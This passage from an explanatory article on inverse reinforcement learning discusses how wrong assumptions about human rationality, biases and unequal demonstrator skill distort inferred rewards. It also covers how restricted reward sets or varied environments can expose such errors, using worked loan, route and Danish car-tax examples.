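Skalse and Abate object that the theory assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues admit that the first assumption is strong, and they give a simple navigation problem where strong log-concavity fails. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the plain distance between two rewards. The choice of measure matters in the loan example, where the inferred repayment is only 1 per cent too high.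 That is a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but it makes a loan worth taking look like a bad one.

### Biases that reveal more

One might expect a perfectly rational person to be the easiest to learn from. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false. They simulated people with eight kinds of departure from rationality, each of which changes one part of the equation for optimal planning:

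- random choice
- an exaggerated or reduced sense of control over chance events
- optimism or pessimism
- distorted gains and losses
- caring mainly about the best moment of an experience
- heavy discounting
- a fixed planning horizon
- hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments with ten states and two actions. Three states carried unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gives 64 possible combinations. A program that was given the exact form and strength of the bias observed 3, 15 or 30 actions and used Bayes' theorem to compute the probability of each combination. Chan and colleagues scored the program by its log loss on the true combination.

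For every bias except the distortion of gains and losses, the program learned more at some strength of the bias than it did from a perfectly rational person. With 30 actions, it learned most from optimism, followed by a reduced sense of control and random choice. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse. The differences were highly statistically significant, but with about 800,000 simulated results, almost any difference would have been. The test statistic implies that the kind of planner accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in log loss.

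A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A softmax chooser at temperature 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so their choices show how strongly they prefer it. In a driving example from Chan and colleagues, a driver who plans well merges in the same way whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side. But short-sightedness can also hide a preference, as it hides the later cost in the left-or-right example.

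All of this assumes that the program has the right model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had it treat people with systematic biases as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In the left-or-right example, suppose the later cost is really 3, but the program starts out considering 0 and 3 equally likely. If the short-sighted person goes left seven times out of ten, a program with a full-horizon model concludes that 0 is more than 9,000 times as likely as 3. It would have done better to stay at even odds. Chan and colleagues also found that a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength could still beat the assumption of noisy rationality, so knowing roughly what kind of mistake people make can help.

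These results come entirely from simulation. Chan and colleagues explain that this is because nobody can assign a person a particular bias, and asking people what they want gives unreliable answers if their reports are also biased.

Researchers could instead try to learn the bias from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues learned a planner from demonstrations on many similar tasks, then inferred the reward in a separate step. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means this can't work without some further assumption. Researchers can start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour, or they can learn the planner from tasks with known rewards, much as Reddy and colleagues did for beliefs about scrambled buttons. In Hong and colleagues' summary, learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

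### Demonstrators of unequal skill

Demonstrations often come from several people who want the same thing but differ in ability. A wrong temperature can distort the inferred reward in this case, and also when a model combines several kinds of feedback.

The usual remedy is to give less skilled people a higher temperature. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show that this can fail even if the researcher knows how skilled everyone is. They analyse a maximum entropy method that sets each person's temperature from a declared limit on how much reward that person loses. They prove that in some cases every reward this method can return rates the truly best policy below another by at least a fixed amount. In the same cases, their own method can get arbitrarily close to a correct answer.

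A skill level describes how much a person loses, while a temperature also implies how likely each mistake is. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 0.8 and 0. An expert is soft-optimal and loses an average of 0.05 per trip. Ten novices know only the second route and always take it, so each loses 0.2 per trip. For soft-optimal people, these losses correspond to temperatures of 0.17 and 0.72. Suppose a researcher fixes the temperatures at these values and fits one reward function, scaled from 0 to 1, to 100 trips by each person. The inferred reward is then 0.53 for the best route and 1 for the second. Soft-optimal novices would sometimes take each of the other routes, so under the model, the novices' agreement is strong evidence that the second route is the best.

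Kim and colleagues drop the temperatures altogether. They keep every reward under which each person's loss stays within the declared limit:

1. For each person, find the rewards under which that person loses no more than their limit.
2. Keep only the rewards that pass for everyone.
3. Choose one of those that remain, using some further rule.

In the example, the expert took the best route on 76 of 100 trips. A limit of 0.05 on the expert's loss therefore rules out any reward that puts the second route ahead of the best one by more than 0.07. Adding novices can't restore any of those rewards, since each new person can only remove rewards from the set.

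If the declared limits overstate a person's skill, the true reward may be excluded from the set, and if they are too generous, almost no reward is excluded. The set also always contains a constant reward, under which no behaviour incurs a loss, so the third step is necessary. Kim and colleagues report experiments with a grid world and with the fine-tuning of language models that agree with the theory. They don't test whether people's losses on the road or in a laboratory are easier to estimate than their temperatures.

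### What can narrow the error

Most of the theorems that count against the soft-optimal model assume that any reward is possible and that the data come from one environment. Researchers can often narrow the set of possible rewards and use data from more than one environment.

Restricting the possible rewards can rule out cases where a wrong model of behaviour distorts the inferred reward. In an extreme example from Skalse and Abate, only one transition carries a reward, so a wrong discount factor is harmless because it does not affect which policies are best. In the loan example, the researcher could take the repayment from the contract and allow no other reason to accept or refuse. The model with the wrong discount factor would then predict acceptance 82 per cent of the time, compared with the observed 62 per cent, and the poor fit would expose the mistake. But if the researcher also allows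 for a general taste for or against borrowing, the model fits again, with an inferred dislike of debt worth 1 unit. A restriction therefore helps only if it is tight enough to make a wrong model fit badly and the person's real reward satisfies it.

Varied environments can also help. Suppose the researcher in the left-or-right example collects equal amounts of data before and after the cost moves. Going left has the same total value in both arrangements, so a full-horizon model must predict the same frequency for both. Its best estimate of the cost is 1.3, which is closer to the true cost of 3 than the original estimate of zero. Its log loss is 0.68 nats, compared with 0.47 for a one-step model that infers the true cost, and this worse fit shows that something is wrong with the model.

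This works only if the person keeps the same goals and way of planning throughout, and the change affects the assumption in doubt. Raising the immediate gain from 1 to 2 would have been useless, because the short-sighted person would go left 88 per cent of the time and the full-horizon model, with its inferred cost of zero, would predict the same.

For economists, a main reason to infer rewards is to predict behaviour when conditions change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied little, past data couldn't show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and computed what would happen under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most people better off, raise more revenue from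 cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

A forecast like this tests the model only if the change happens and someone compares the outcome with rival models' predictions. The Danish reform would be an especially good test of the assumption that buyers consider the full horizon, because it moves a cost from the day of purchase to the years that follow. If buyers give less weight to future petrol bills than the model assumes, their response to the two taxes will differ from the forecast, even if the model fitted their behaviour well under the old taxes.
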